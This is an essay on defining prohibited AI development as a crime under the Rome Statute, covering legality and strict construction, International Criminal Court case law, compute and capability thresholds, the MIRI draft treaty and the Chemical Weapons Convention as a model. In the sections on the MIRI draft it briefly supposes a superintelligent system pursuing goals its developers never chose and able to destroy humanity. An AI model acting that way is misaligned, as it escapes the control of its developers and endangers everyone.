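# Defining prohibited AI development as an international crime: legality, technical lists and gravity

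## The Rome Statute's rules on defining crimes, and the proposals to add AI development

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals, but not companies or governments, for the gravest international crimes. It works under the Rome Statute, a treaty that states adopted on 17 July 1998 and that came into force on 1 July 2002. The Court has 125 member states and complements national courts.

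A few writers on the risks of advanced AI have suggested using the Court to deter people from building prohibited kinds of AI system. Building such systems is not currently a crime under the Statute, and no state appears to have proposed making it one. The crime would be difficult to draft because AI capabilities and training methods change within months. The Statute requires a crime to be defined before the conduct takes place, and judges must read the definition narrowly.

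### The Court and its four crimes

Article 5 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* limits the Court to four crimes, which it describes as "the most serious crimes of concern to the international community as a whole". Genocide is killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or committing any of four other listed acts against them, with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement or torture, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population by someone who knows of the attack. War crimes are serious breaches of the law of armed conflict. Aggression is a leader's use of their state's armed force in manifest violation of the United Nations Charter.

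The crime of aggression is a useful precedent for adding a crime to the Statute. The 1998 text listed aggression but did not define it, and the Court could not act on it until states agreed on a definition. They eventually did, and the definition is now Article 8 bis of the ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021). Even so, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that only 49 of the 125 member states have ratified the amendments and that the Court has not opened any investigation into aggression since it gained the power to do so.

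None of the four crimes covers developing an AI system as such. Training a powerful model does not in itself involve killing members of a group, attacking a civilian population or taking part in a war. The Statute can apply when someone uses an AI system to commit an existing crime, and most current legal writing on AI and the Court is about that. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) examines whether firms that supply AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* covers the Statute's rules on who is liable for a crime besides the person who physically carries it out. The ICCBA's *Position Paper*, from a working group of the Court's bar association, welcomes the Prosecutor's plan to treat AI-facilitated conduct within the existing Statute.

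### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Under the principle of legality, or *nullum crimen sine lege*, no one may be punished for conduct that was not a crime under the law when it took place. Article 22 of the Rome Statute sets out this principle in three paragraphs, which the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law* reproduces with the rest of Part 3.

Under paragraph 1, a person is criminally responsible only if the conduct was a crime within the Court's jurisdiction when it took place. For example, if states added a crime of training a prohibited AI system and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2030, a developer who finished training such a system in December 2029 would have committed no crime under the Statute, even if the system did great damage in 2031. To reach people who keep or run systems trained before that date, states would have to include keeping and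 running them in the definition of the crime.

Paragraph 2 contains the rule of strict construction. Judges must read the definition of a crime narrowly and may not extend it by analogy. If the definition is ambiguous, they must adopt the reading that favours the person being investigated, prosecuted or convicted. Suppose, in another invented example, that the new crime forbids "training" a system above a certain level, and a developer reaches that level by joining two existing models without training anything. A prosecutor could not argue that joining models is close enough to training them, even if the result is just as dangerous. If the text left it unclear whether adjusting a finished model counts as training, a developer who did so would get the benefit of the doubt. One would have to check the Court's case law to see how strictly its judges apply this rule in practice.

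Under paragraph 3, conduct can still be criminal under international law independently of the Statute. States could therefore create an AI crime in a separate treaty without amending the Statute, but paragraph 1 would still prevent the Court from trying it.

Article 23 adds the companion rule on punishment: the Court may punish a convicted person only as the Statute allows.

### Article 24 and changes in the law

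Article 24(1) rules out responsibility for conduct before the Statute came into force. If states add a crime later, protection against retroactive prosecution comes mainly from Article 22(1), which requires the conduct to have been a crime within the Court's jurisdiction when it took place.

Under Article 24(2), if the law applicable to a case changes before the final judgment, the Court must apply the version more favourable to the accused. Where a crime is defined by a numerical limit, a developer therefore keeps the old limit if states tighten it after the conduct, but can claim the new one if they relax it, and may be acquitted for a training run that was plainly criminal when it began. It is less clear whether revising a technical list counts as changing "the law" in this sense, and a drafter would do well to settle this in the text.

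Articles 30 and 32 also affect what a developer must know to be convicted. Under Article 30, the prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge, and knowledge includes awareness that a relevant circumstance exists. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is an excuse only if it removes that mental element, and a mistake about whether the conduct is a crime is generally no excuse. A developer who honestly miscalculated the size of a training run might therefore have a defence, but one who calculated it correctly and never looked up the limit probably would not, unless the drafters made knowledge of the limit part of the crime.

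### The four demands of legality

Lawyers commonly divide legality into four requirements, which are useful to consider separately because a definition of an AI crime could meet one and fail another.

| Demand | What it asks | Basis in the Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The crime stands in a legal text, and judges do not create it | Article 22(1) |
| Prior | The text was in force before the conduct | Articles 22(1) and 24(1) |
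| Certain | A person can tell from the text what the law forbids | No separate sentence; Article 22(2) gives the accused the benefit of ambiguity |
| Strictly read | Judges do not stretch the text to similar conduct | Article 22(2) |

With AI, these demands conflict. A drafter who wants certainty will use numerical limits, but these go out of date. Updating them often, particularly through a body outside the Statute, raises doubts about whether the crime is still written in the required sense and whether each new version was in force when the conduct took place. Broad wording lasts longer but gives developers less warning, and any doubt about its meaning helps the defence.

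### How people measure AI development

The numbers drafters have in mind mostly concern training. A current AI model contains billions, sometimes trillions, of adjustable values, and training is the automated process that sets them. A training run is one instance of this process, from its start to a usable model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in the run, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

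The totals are very large. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. Such thresholds appeal to criminal lawyers because a developer can usually work out how much compute a model will use before starting to train it.

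Even this measure is imprecise. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that experts disagree on whether to count only pre-training, the long main phase, or also the computing power later used to improve and run the model. Officials can issue guidance on this point when the measure is part of a regulation, but if it defined a crime under the Statute, Article 22(2) would push judges towards the count that favours the accused.

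A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as a test score, above which a duty or prohibition applies. It comes closer to what people fear. But Scher and colleagues say that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities, so a developer often cannot know the score in advance. Scholefield and colleagues add that rewording a test question can noticeably change the result. A prosecutor would therefore find it hard to prove that the accused knew, during training, that the system would pass the threshold. Either kind of threshold may also fail to pick out the dangerous work.

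### Who has suggested an international crime

The most direct suggestion is in a footnote by Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues for halting the race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans across cognitive tasks. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a model treaty, the MIRI draft agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and ban research that advances towards ASI. A technical body could revise the categories of restricted research as conditions changed.

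Article IX of the draft leaves punishment to national law, but it would require each state to enact penalties that are proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter. In their commentary, the drafters say that the penalties may need to be severe. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, with its fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosures, and the heavier punishments for treason. In a footnote to the word "treason", they add that parties "may wish to explore expanding the concept of crimes against humanity" to include a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". *Article IX*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on the danger of ASI, includes the same note in an annotated version of the treaty.

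The definition goes no further, and it would not satisfy Article 22. "Deliberately" is the clearest part. It excludes a scientist who reaches a forbidden result by accident, for whom the draft treaty provides a separate reporting channel. The closing phrase is much less clear. It might mean that the accused must have known that ASI would harm humanity and gone ahead regardless, or it might only express the drafters' own view that building ASI is always at humanity's expense. The choice between these readings would decide most of the important cases, since many developers say, and may well believe, that their work will benefit everyone. Because the text is ambiguous, judges would have to adopt the first reading and acquit them.

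The idea also does not fit easily within crimes against humanity as currently defined. Article 7 requires an attack on a civilian population, and the person the footnote describes may not have attacked anyone yet. Judges could not extend the article by analogy, so states would have to amend it or create a new crime. Article 25 would then extend responsibility well beyond the researcher. It covers anyone who orders or solicits a crime, which could include an executive, and anyone who supplies the means for the purpose of facilitating it. A data centre operator who only knew what a customer was doing would not meet that purpose requirement. Knowledge would be enough only if a group acting with a common purpose committed the crime and the operator intentionally contributed to it, knowing what the group intended.

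An older proposal defines the crime by the harm instead of the technology. *International criminal law and the future of humanity* argues for a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, with its own convention, because emerging technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses are spreading. An AI developer would rarely be guilty of omnicide, because someone who recklessly risks everyone's life does not intend to destroy humanity.

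The fullest discussion of the Court as a model is a blog article, Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, February 2025). Pearce assumes that states have agreed to a moratorium, for instance through a global limit on computing power, and asks who would enforce it. He notes that writers on AI treaties usually look to arms control, but arms control bodies deal mainly with states, while private companies and individual researchers do most AI development. The Court is the leading international example of enforcing obligations against individuals.

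Pearce suggests that the drafters of an AI treaty could adopt the Rome Statute's principle of complementarity, under which national courts have the first claim on a case, instead of inventing their own rules on jurisdiction. Part 9 of the Statute, on cooperation, could be a model for cases where the data centre, the developers and the company are in different countries. He also warns that an AI treaty might face the same disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy as the International Criminal Court. He is especially concerned with what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", where a corporation develops AI unlawfully in one country and profits from it in another.

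Pearce concedes that the Court tries only natural persons, while the obvious subjects of AI rules are corporations. He also concedes that people may reasonably regard genocide and war crimes as far more heinous than exceeding a limit on AI development, and that the Court is often criticized even in its present role. He thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. The point about corporations weakens his case most, because the loophole he describes concerns corporate profit, and convicting one engineer would not remove that profit. In his article, he supports international oversight with penalties, also citing the EU AI Act and its fines of up to 35 million euros, but he neither proposes nor defines a crime.

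The literature consists of only one footnote, one article about enforcement and a related proposal on omnicide. No fuller proposal appears to have followed by the end of November 2026. Campaigners have concentrated on national bans and treaties. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, from June 2026, calls for a domestic ban in the United States and an international agreement. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence domestically and oblige the government to seek an international agreement. Miotti also describes similar legislation that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced in the United States.

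Ecocide, the proposed crime of severe environmental destruction, is much further along than AI development, which has no sponsoring state or proposed text. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally submitted an amendment on ecocide on 9 September 2024. By the end of that year, Vanuatu's proposal was before a working group of the ICC Assembly of States Parties, where member states vote on amendments.

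The United States and China, on which the MIRI draft agreement depends, are not members of the Court. However the crime was defined, the Court would have no jurisdiction over an American who trained a forbidden system in an American data centre unless the UN Security Council referred the case, and both countries hold a veto there. The timing is also poor. Mark Kersten reports in Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) that the United States wants an amendment to exempt the citizens of all non-member states, wherever they commit their crimes, and has set a six-month grace period before sanctions on the Court take effect. Prospect's *Europe must step up to defend the ICC* describes a meeting in November 2026 at which the American, Chinese and Russian leaders jointly warned the Court against abusing its jurisdiction.

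### Four views on how to draft the crime

If states did take up the idea, they would have to decide where the details of the definition should go, and there are four main views:

- The Statute could define the crime in general words, by the purpose or danger of the work, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits chemicals by their intended use.
- The Statute could state the prohibition and leave the technical limits to an annex that states update, on the pattern of the weapons annex for which Article 8(2)(b)(xx) provides.
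- The details could go into the Elements of Crimes, a separate text in which the Assembly of States Parties breaks each crime down into the facts that a prosecutor must prove.
- States could leave the Statute alone and agree, in an AI treaty, to punish prohibited development under their own national law.

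## How strictly judges at the International Criminal Court read the definition of a crime

The choice between these four views depends partly on how much open wording the Court's judges will accept. Article 22(2) seems to allow very little, but when Schabas surveyed decisions up to late 2016 in *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute*, he found only a few that applied it. Judges far more often cite the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that sets general rules for interpreting treaties.

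The rule was a late addition to the Statute. In 1994, an early draft by the International Law Commission, a UN body, included a provision on legality but did not mention strict construction. A reference to analogy entered the negotiations in August 1996, and the phrase "strictly construed" appeared only in April 1998, in a footnote. Schabas thinks many delegates cared more about protecting states than defendants. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had read their own statute broadly, for example by applying the law of war crimes to civil wars. Governments accepted that result at the Rome conference, but they may not have wanted the new Court's judges to develop the law in the same way.

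An early proposal at the conference would also have stopped judges from applying a definition to conduct "not clearly criminal under it". Delegates replaced this phrase with the present sentence on ambiguity. The change gives some support to the view that Article 22(2) helps the accused only when a real ambiguity remains.

### The dispute over method

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, judges give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 lets them consult the drafting records to confirm that meaning, or to settle it if applying Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. One purpose of the Rome Statute is to end impunity for the worst crimes, so arguments from purpose tend to help the prosecution. Judges disagree about whether they may use such arguments before they apply Article 22(2).

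In December 2012, Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert wrote a separate opinion in the case of Mathieu Ngudjolo, whom the prosecutor had charged over a 2003 attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. In a passage that Schabas quotes, she said that the strict construction rule in Article 22(2) "overrides the conventional methods of treaty interpretation", particularly arguments from purpose, when judges interpret provisions on individual criminal responsibility. She thought the drafters had wanted to prevent judicial creativity and make the law predictable.

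The majority of a Trial Chamber rejected this view in another judgment in March 2014, in the case of Germain Katanga, Ngudjolo's former co-accused. They convicted him as an accessory to murder as a crime against humanity and to four war crimes (ICC, *Germain Katanga found guilty of four counts of war crimes*, 2014). Van den Wyngaert wrote a 170-page dissent (*Some Thoughts on the Katanga Judgment*, 2014).

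On method, the disputed words were "in case of ambiguity" in Article 22(2) itself. The ICC's Katanga trial judgment (2014) attributes the opposing argument to Van den Wyngaert and several academics, and its discussion of method records no defence argument. These critics said that judges who interpret a crime in the light of the need to end impunity may breach the principle of legality. The majority replied by setting out an order of work:

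1. Judges apply Article 31 as a whole, considering text, context and purpose together. If the Statute does not resolve a point, they may look to other rules of international law and to the case law of other tribunals.
2. They may then consult the drafting records under Article 32.
3. They must discard any broad reading that would harm the accused, and may not apply a crime to situations that its wording does not expressly cover.
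4. If the meaning is still in doubt, they adopt the reading that favours the accused.

The majority reasoned that if judges applied the benefit of the doubt first, they would have to side with the accused automatically and could not interpret the text in good faith. The majority also accepted that the aim of ending impunity cannot justify going beyond the treaty's terms. Their third step is the hardest to apply because they did not explain how to tell a broad reading from a correct one.

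Later opinions mostly support the majority's order of interpretation, so Van den Wyngaert's approach appears to be a minority position. In 2016, Judge Eboe-Osuji wrote in a case about violence in Kenya that the rule favouring the accused is "not the first port of call". His remarks were not necessary to the decision, but they are the longest discussion of Article 22(2) that Schabas found. Also in 2016, the Appeals Chamber said the rule applies "where ambiguity arises", but did not decide whether it applied in that case.

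In a hypothetical case, a developer exceeds a limit on "training" by adjusting a finished model. The outcome could depend on when judges apply strict construction. If they applied it first, doubt about whether "training" covers such adjustments would probably be enough for an acquittal. Under the Katanga approach, they would first consider how engineers use the word, what the neighbouring provisions cover and what the ban is for, which might remove the doubt and lead to a conviction.

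The same applies to the phrase "at the expense of the people of Earth" in the MIRI footnote. If states adopted those words to prevent anyone from building ASI, judges could use that purpose to choose the wider reading, so a developer with good intentions could not be sure of an acquittal.

### Bemba: intent and causation

Strict construction affected the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In June 2009, a Pre-Trial Chamber had to decide whether there was enough evidence to try him for murder, rape and other crimes by those troops. The prosecutor argued mainly that Bemba had jointly carried out a plan that led to the crimes, and alternatively that he was responsible as a commander.

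The main case depended on Article 30, under which a person intends a consequence if they know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the judges held that this does not cover recklessness, where someone foresees that a consequence might follow and takes the risk. They read "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty, and pointed out that the drafters could have written "may occur". The drafting records supported this reading, because delegates in Rome had deleted a paragraph on recklessness. The judges added that their reading was consistent with Article 22(2) and kept them from widening the law merely to catch more people.

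The evidence showed at most that Bemba had foreseen the crimes as a possibility, so the main case failed. A developer who thought that a new system had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe would be in a similar position if the crime required intent to cause one. To cover that developer, the drafters would have to provide expressly for a lower standard, and the judges accepted that the Statute or the Elements of Crimes may do so.

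The alternative case depended on Article 28(a), which makes a military commander responsible for crimes that forces under his control commit "as a result of" his failure to control them properly. Amnesty International (2009), which submitted observations as an outside party, described the case as the Court's first opportunity to analyse this form of responsibility. The dispute was over whether the prosecutor must prove that the commander's failure contributed to the crimes. The ICC's 2009 decision records no defence argument in its paragraphs on causation. The view that this proof is unnecessary came from earlier tribunals, whose statutes did not contain the words "as a result of".

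The judges held that those words create a requirement of causation, and that Article 22(2) required them to interpret the provision strictly. The text does not specify how close the causal link must be, so they had to decide. They considered asking whether the crimes would have happened if Bemba had done his duty, but thought this impossible to establish with certainty when the accusation is a failure to act. They settled on a looser test, under which it is enough that the commander's failure to prevent the crimes increased the risk that his forces would commit them.

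Strict construction gave the defence another element to contest, but the judges then made that element easier to prove. They did not mention Article 22(2) at this second step. A defence lawyer could fairly object that even if someone raised the risk of a crime, the crime did not necessarily happen "as a result".

The trial judges did not settle the matter. Schabas reports that Judge Ozaki relied on Article 22(2) in 2016 to require a link between the commander's failure and the crimes. Judge Steiner agreed with the outcome of the trial but thought the judgment could have explained "as a result of" and the level of causation more fully (*Separate Opinion of Steiner*, 2016). The Appeals Chamber reversed Bemba's convictions in 2018. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* criticises that ruling for weakening command responsibility. The 2009 decision is still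 a useful example of judges applying Article 22(2), but later judges need not follow it.

### Broad readings of "organizational policy" and "attack"

Judges have also left some terms open. The attack on civilians in a crime against humanity must follow a "State or organizational policy". In March 2010, a Pre-Trial Chamber had to decide what kind of group counts as an organization before it could authorise an investigation in Kenya. No one had been accused yet, so the judges heard no defence argument. The majority conceded that the Statute "is unclear" on the criteria and chose to assess groups case by case instead of adopting a rigid definition. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul compared the text in different languages and dissented, favouring a much narrower meaning.

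Schabas notes that neither side used Article 22(2) to settle the point. This is surprising, because the majority had admitted that the text was unclear, and the Article protects people under investigation as well as those on trial. The judges evidently did not think that an unclear term had to be given its narrowest meaning.

The second example is the word "attack". Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi helped to organise the destruction of mausoleums in Timbuktu in 2012, while rebels controlled the city. The men who destroyed them used pickaxes and iron bars, and there appears to have been no fighting nearby. Al Mahdi pleaded guilty to directing an attack against religious buildings and historic monuments, and the Court convicted him in September 2016.

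Schabas argues that Al Mahdi's conduct was not an "attack". Earlier chambers had taken the meaning of that word from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the Red Cross commentary on the protocol explains it as combat action. The 1907 Hague Regulations have one article on religious buildings during sieges and bombardments, and another on damage to such buildings in territory under military control. According to Schabas, the drafters of the Rome Statute considered a text based on the second article and then chose one based on the first. Al Mahdi's conduct broke the 1907 rules, but on this argument the Statute did not make it a crime.

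The argument from the drafting history is strong and resembles the reasoning the Bemba judges used to exclude recklessness. However, Al Mahdi pleaded guilty, so no defence lawyer pressed it at trial. The case shows that judges can miss or accept a broad reading when nobody contests it, but it is weaker evidence of how they would rule in a contested case.

### Ongwen: forced marriage as an "other inhumane act"

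The most useful case on deliberately open wording is that of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. The list of crimes against humanity in Article 7(1) ends with "other inhumane acts of a similar character" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to body or health. Forced marriage is not on the list, but the prosecutor charged Ongwen with it under this clause. The case note *Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* records that this was the first time the prosecutor had done so. In the earlier case against Katanga and Ngudjolo, the prosecutor had treated similar conduct as sexual slavery.

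The Trial Chamber convicted Ongwen in February 2021 of forced marriage and many other crimes. His total sentence was 25 years, according to the ICC's summary of the appeal judgment (2022). His lawyers raised 90 grounds of appeal, including an objection based on legality. According to another case note, *ICC: Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* (2023), they argued that the conviction impermissibly extended the Court's jurisdiction and punished conduct that was not a crime under the law. They also argued that the relationships were "mere cohabitation" because they lacked the parental consent that Acholi custom requires for a marriage.

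Baines, de Brouwer and colleagues (2021), outside experts whom the Appeals Chamber had allowed to make submissions, replied that forced marriage was not a "new" crime. Other courts had already recognised it as an inhumane act.

In December 2022, the Appeals Chamber rejected the defence's objections in the ICC's *Ongwen case* and upheld the trial judges' interpretation. It described "other inhumane acts" as a residual category that covers only acts that are similar in character and gravity to the listed crimes and cause great suffering or serious injury. It held that, with those limits, the category is consistent with human rights law and does not breach the principle of legality. It then identified the imposition of a conjugal union as the central element of forced marriage and held that forced marriage falls within the category.

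On this reasoning, the crime defined in the Statute was the category, which existed before Ongwen acted, and forced marriage was one way of committing it. The judges could say that they were applying the words "similar character" and not extending the list by analogy. The distinction is narrow, because deciding whether one act resembles another is much like reasoning by analogy. But the Statute requires judges to make this comparison, and limits it to acts that involve intent and serious harm.

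A clause of this kind would be harder to apply to AI development. Judges can compare other acts with murder, enslavement and torture because they know what those crimes do to their victims. If a definition prohibited several named kinds of training run and "other work of a similar character", judges would find it harder to say what the named training runs had in common, particularly if none had yet harmed anyone.

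### The scholarly dispute over strict legality

Corsi says in *An Argument for Strict Legality in International Criminal Law*, a 2019 article in a Georgetown law journal, that judges should apply the requirements of legality in full and that states should write an international criminal code with sentencing guidelines. She regards legality as a fundamental human right and thinks strict rules would help international courts answer accusations of political bias.

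Corsi's main examples are the definitions of rape at the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Judges there acknowledged that international law did not define rape, and different chambers then produced different definitions. In 1998, one chamber extended the term to forced oral penetration, reasoning that this best protected human dignity. Corsi sees this as a breach of legality, however terrible the conduct. She rejects the reply that national law or the law of war gave the accused sufficient warning. In her view, national law gives notice only of national crimes, and an international prohibition does not make breaking it a crime.

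Her last point applies to an AI treaty. If states agreed to ban certain training runs and said nothing about punishment, a developer would know that the runs were forbidden but would have no notice that conducting them was an international crime.

Corsi acknowledges that her approach would sometimes let people go free after heinous acts, which her opponents consider the greater injustice. She cites the jurist Hans Kelsen, who argued in 1947 that punishing those responsible for the Second World War mattered more than the rule against retroactive laws. Others argue that international criminal law deals with forms of evil that states cannot always anticipate. Judge Eboe-Osuji favoured broad readings that protect the people a law is meant to benefit, and European human rights law also allows judges to develop the law to some extent.

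The argument for letting judges develop the law to cover unforeseen evils has mostly concerned acts such as rape and mass killing, which nobody could think innocent. It may look suited to AI, because new methods appear faster than states can amend a treaty. But it is much weaker when the accused can learn that the conduct is wrong only by reading the rule. For example, a developer who trains a model slightly above a technical limit may be doing the same work that was lawful just below it.

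Schabas focuses more on the failure to apply the law than on reforming it. He concludes that the only provision the Court has read strictly is Article 22(2), the strict-construction rule itself. He overstates this, because he also reports the Bemba decision, in which a narrow reading of Article 30 defeated the prosecutor's main case. His observation that judges have mostly applied the rule to intent and forms of responsibility, and have seldom cited it when interpreting the crimes themselves, is better supported. The later Ongwen appeal did address a legality challenge to one of the listed crimes.

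Corsi's examples show why states might want a rule like Article 22(2), but not how the Court applies it, because the statutes of the tribunals she criticises had no equivalent. *Mapping interpretation by the International Criminal Court*, an empirical study with a small sample, found that the Court's flexible use of the Vienna Convention may be inconsistent with strict construction. It recommends that judges explain their method more fully. Together with the Kenya decision, the study's finding suggests that a defendant cannot rely on Article 22(2) to exclude every doubtful reading.

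### A working test for new wording

The decisions suggest four questions for anyone drafting a new crime. The Court has not adopted these questions as a test, and a drafter should also check its decisions since the Ongwen appeal judgment of December 2022.

1. Do the words have a settled meaning? Judges look at ordinary usage, dictionaries and other treaties before they find an ambiguity. Many terms in the law of war have a long history. "Superintelligence" and "frontier model" do not, so judges would have less material with which to resolve a doubt against the accused.
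2. Does open wording come with its own limits? The clause on inhumane acts survived because the Statute supplies a list for comparison and requires both intent and serious harm. "Organizational policy" survived without a precise definition, but it is one part of a crime that also requires an attack on civilians and acts such as murder. Neither case shows that judges would accept an open term that had to define the whole crime.
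3. Did the drafters include limiting words or reject a wider version? In Bemba, judges gave effect to "will occur" and "as a result of", and treated the deletion of recklessness as evidence against a broad reading. But they chose a loose standard of causation where the text set none, so drafters who want a demanding standard should write it down.
4. Does a doubt remain after judges have considered the text, context, purpose and drafting records? If so, the accused should benefit. A drafter who leaves a question open cannot safely assume that judges will answer it for the prosecution.

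The following wordings are invented, and the comments are predictions from these cases.

| Possible wording | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Training an AI system with more than a stated amount of compute" | Judges could apply it to ordinary training runs. Disputes would concern what counts as training and which operations to count. |
| "The listed training runs and other work of a similar character, where the accused intends serious harm to human life" | The closest to the clause in Ongwen. The intent requirement would exclude most developers. |
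| "Developing AI that may endanger humanity" | Judges would have no list for comparison and no stated level of danger. The defence would have a strong argument that the doubt remains. |
| "Developing AI with reckless disregard for human life" | The express reference to recklessness could displace the default rule in Article 30. Judges would still have to decide how large a risk is reckless. |

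## The case for a general definition in words

Detailed wording about AI would soon go out of date. A general definition would prohibit work based on its purpose or danger, regardless of the method or computing power used, so States would not have to amend the Rome Statute each time training methods changed. The drawback is that open wording gives the defence something to argue about.

Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend the broad definition of AI in the MIRI draft agreement. They call ASI "a moving target" and warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to find another route to superintelligence. Their definition covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They concede that this may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

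General wording also deals with developers who stay just under a limit. Suppose the law prohibited training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer planned a run of 9.9 × 10^23 with a new and much more efficient method. The run would be lawful however dangerous the resulting model was. This is a realistic example because models trained with the same amount of compute become more capable as algorithms and data improve. If the law instead defined the crime by the danger, the size of the run would only be evidence of how dangerous the model was.

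A general definition can also express what is wrong with the conduct. Pearce's comparison between genocide and exceeding a limit on AI development looks different if the crime is defined as knowingly putting everyone's life at risk. A general definition arguably gives developers fairer warning too, because they can overlook a figure in a technical list, but someone who believes a system could kill everyone does not need a list to know that building it is wrong.

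The Statute already contains a crime that partly works this way. In 2017, states added the crime of using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so the definition depends on what the weapon is for. By November 2024, 20 states had ratified the amendment, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024). Scher and colleagues cite the earlier treaty on these weapons as a precedent for preventing a dangerous technology. However, the crime is using the weapon, and the treaty is not designed to stop people from testing one or making one by accident. An AI crime would have to apply at an earlier stage.

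### How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon

The best-known general definition of this kind is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Article II does not define a chemical weapon by naming substances. It works in three steps:

1. It begins with all toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Its origin and method of production do not matter.
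2. It then excludes chemicals intended for purposes that the Convention does not prohibit. These include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals and law enforcement.
3. The exclusion applies only as long as the types and quantities of chemicals are consistent with the permitted purpose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The condition on types and quantities prevents a claimed permitted purpose from becoming an easy excuse. A laboratory can plausibly say that it is testing an antidote if it holds a few milligrams of nerve agent, but not if it holds several tonnes.

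The Chemical Weapons Convention's general definition depends on a chemical's toxicity and purpose, not its name or formula, so it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 was therefore a chemical weapon under the Convention before states added such agents to its schedules.

The test of types and quantities would work fairly well for AI. If a company said it was training a model to read X-rays but used a thousand times more compute than such models need, a court could reasonably doubt the explanation.

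The rest of the criterion is harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can measure whether a substance is toxic, but no comparable test shows whether an AI system could cause a global catastrophe. Most of the people whom the MIRI drafters want to stop would also pass the test of purpose. A company that hopes to cure diseases with superintelligence has a medical purpose, and one that hopes to sell it has an industrial purpose. The main danger Scher and colleagues describe is that a system would pursue goals its developers never chose. An AI crime would therefore have to depend on the danger of the work, with no exception for developers who mean well.

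The Convention also mainly binds states, which must pass their own criminal laws to enforce it. The United States law copies the general definition, and the Supreme Court considered its reach in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and door knob, and the rival suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Three justices thought the law plainly covered this. The majority read it more narrowly and overturned the conviction, because it doubted that Congress had meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons offence. The decision rested partly on the division of powers between the federal government and the states, so it is not a direct guide to the Rome Statute, but it shows that a definition broad enough to cover every future weapon can also cover trivial conduct.

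### The MIRI definition of superintelligence

The MIRI draft agreement defines ASI by its capabilities, as an AI system whose thinking is so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has the same definition. Its writers say they are "not well-versed in international law", and they were drafting obligations for states, not trying to meet the standard a criminal court would apply.

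If states made it a crime to develop ASI in this sense, a prosecutor would normally have to prove the following:

- The accused took part in developing the system.
- The system could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity.
- The accused acted intentionally and knew that the system had, or would have, this ability.

The second point would be extremely hard to prove. Investigators could test a system's skill at planning, hacking or designing pathogens, but the defence could reply that none of these skills shows that the system would overcome all human resistance. Only the catastrophe itself would prove that conclusively. The word "successfully" adds to the difficulty because, read strictly, it excludes a system that could kill half of humanity and no more.

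The third point is easier to prove than it looks because the definition uses the word "could". The prosecutor would not have to show that the accused wanted or expected a catastrophe. A developer might sincerely believe that a system would remain harmless and still know that it could destroy humanity. In this respect the definition is better than the phrase "at the expense of the people of Earth" in the MIRI footnote, which leaves it unclear whether well-meaning developers are covered.

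A crime of developing ASI would be of little use if prosecutors had to wait until the system existed. Article I of the MIRI draft therefore also prohibits seeking to develop ASI. The prosecutor would have to prove what the accused was trying to build, using evidence such as internal plans, emails and training code. Article 25(3)(f) of the Rome Statute similarly punishes attempts once a person has taken a substantial step towards committing a crime.

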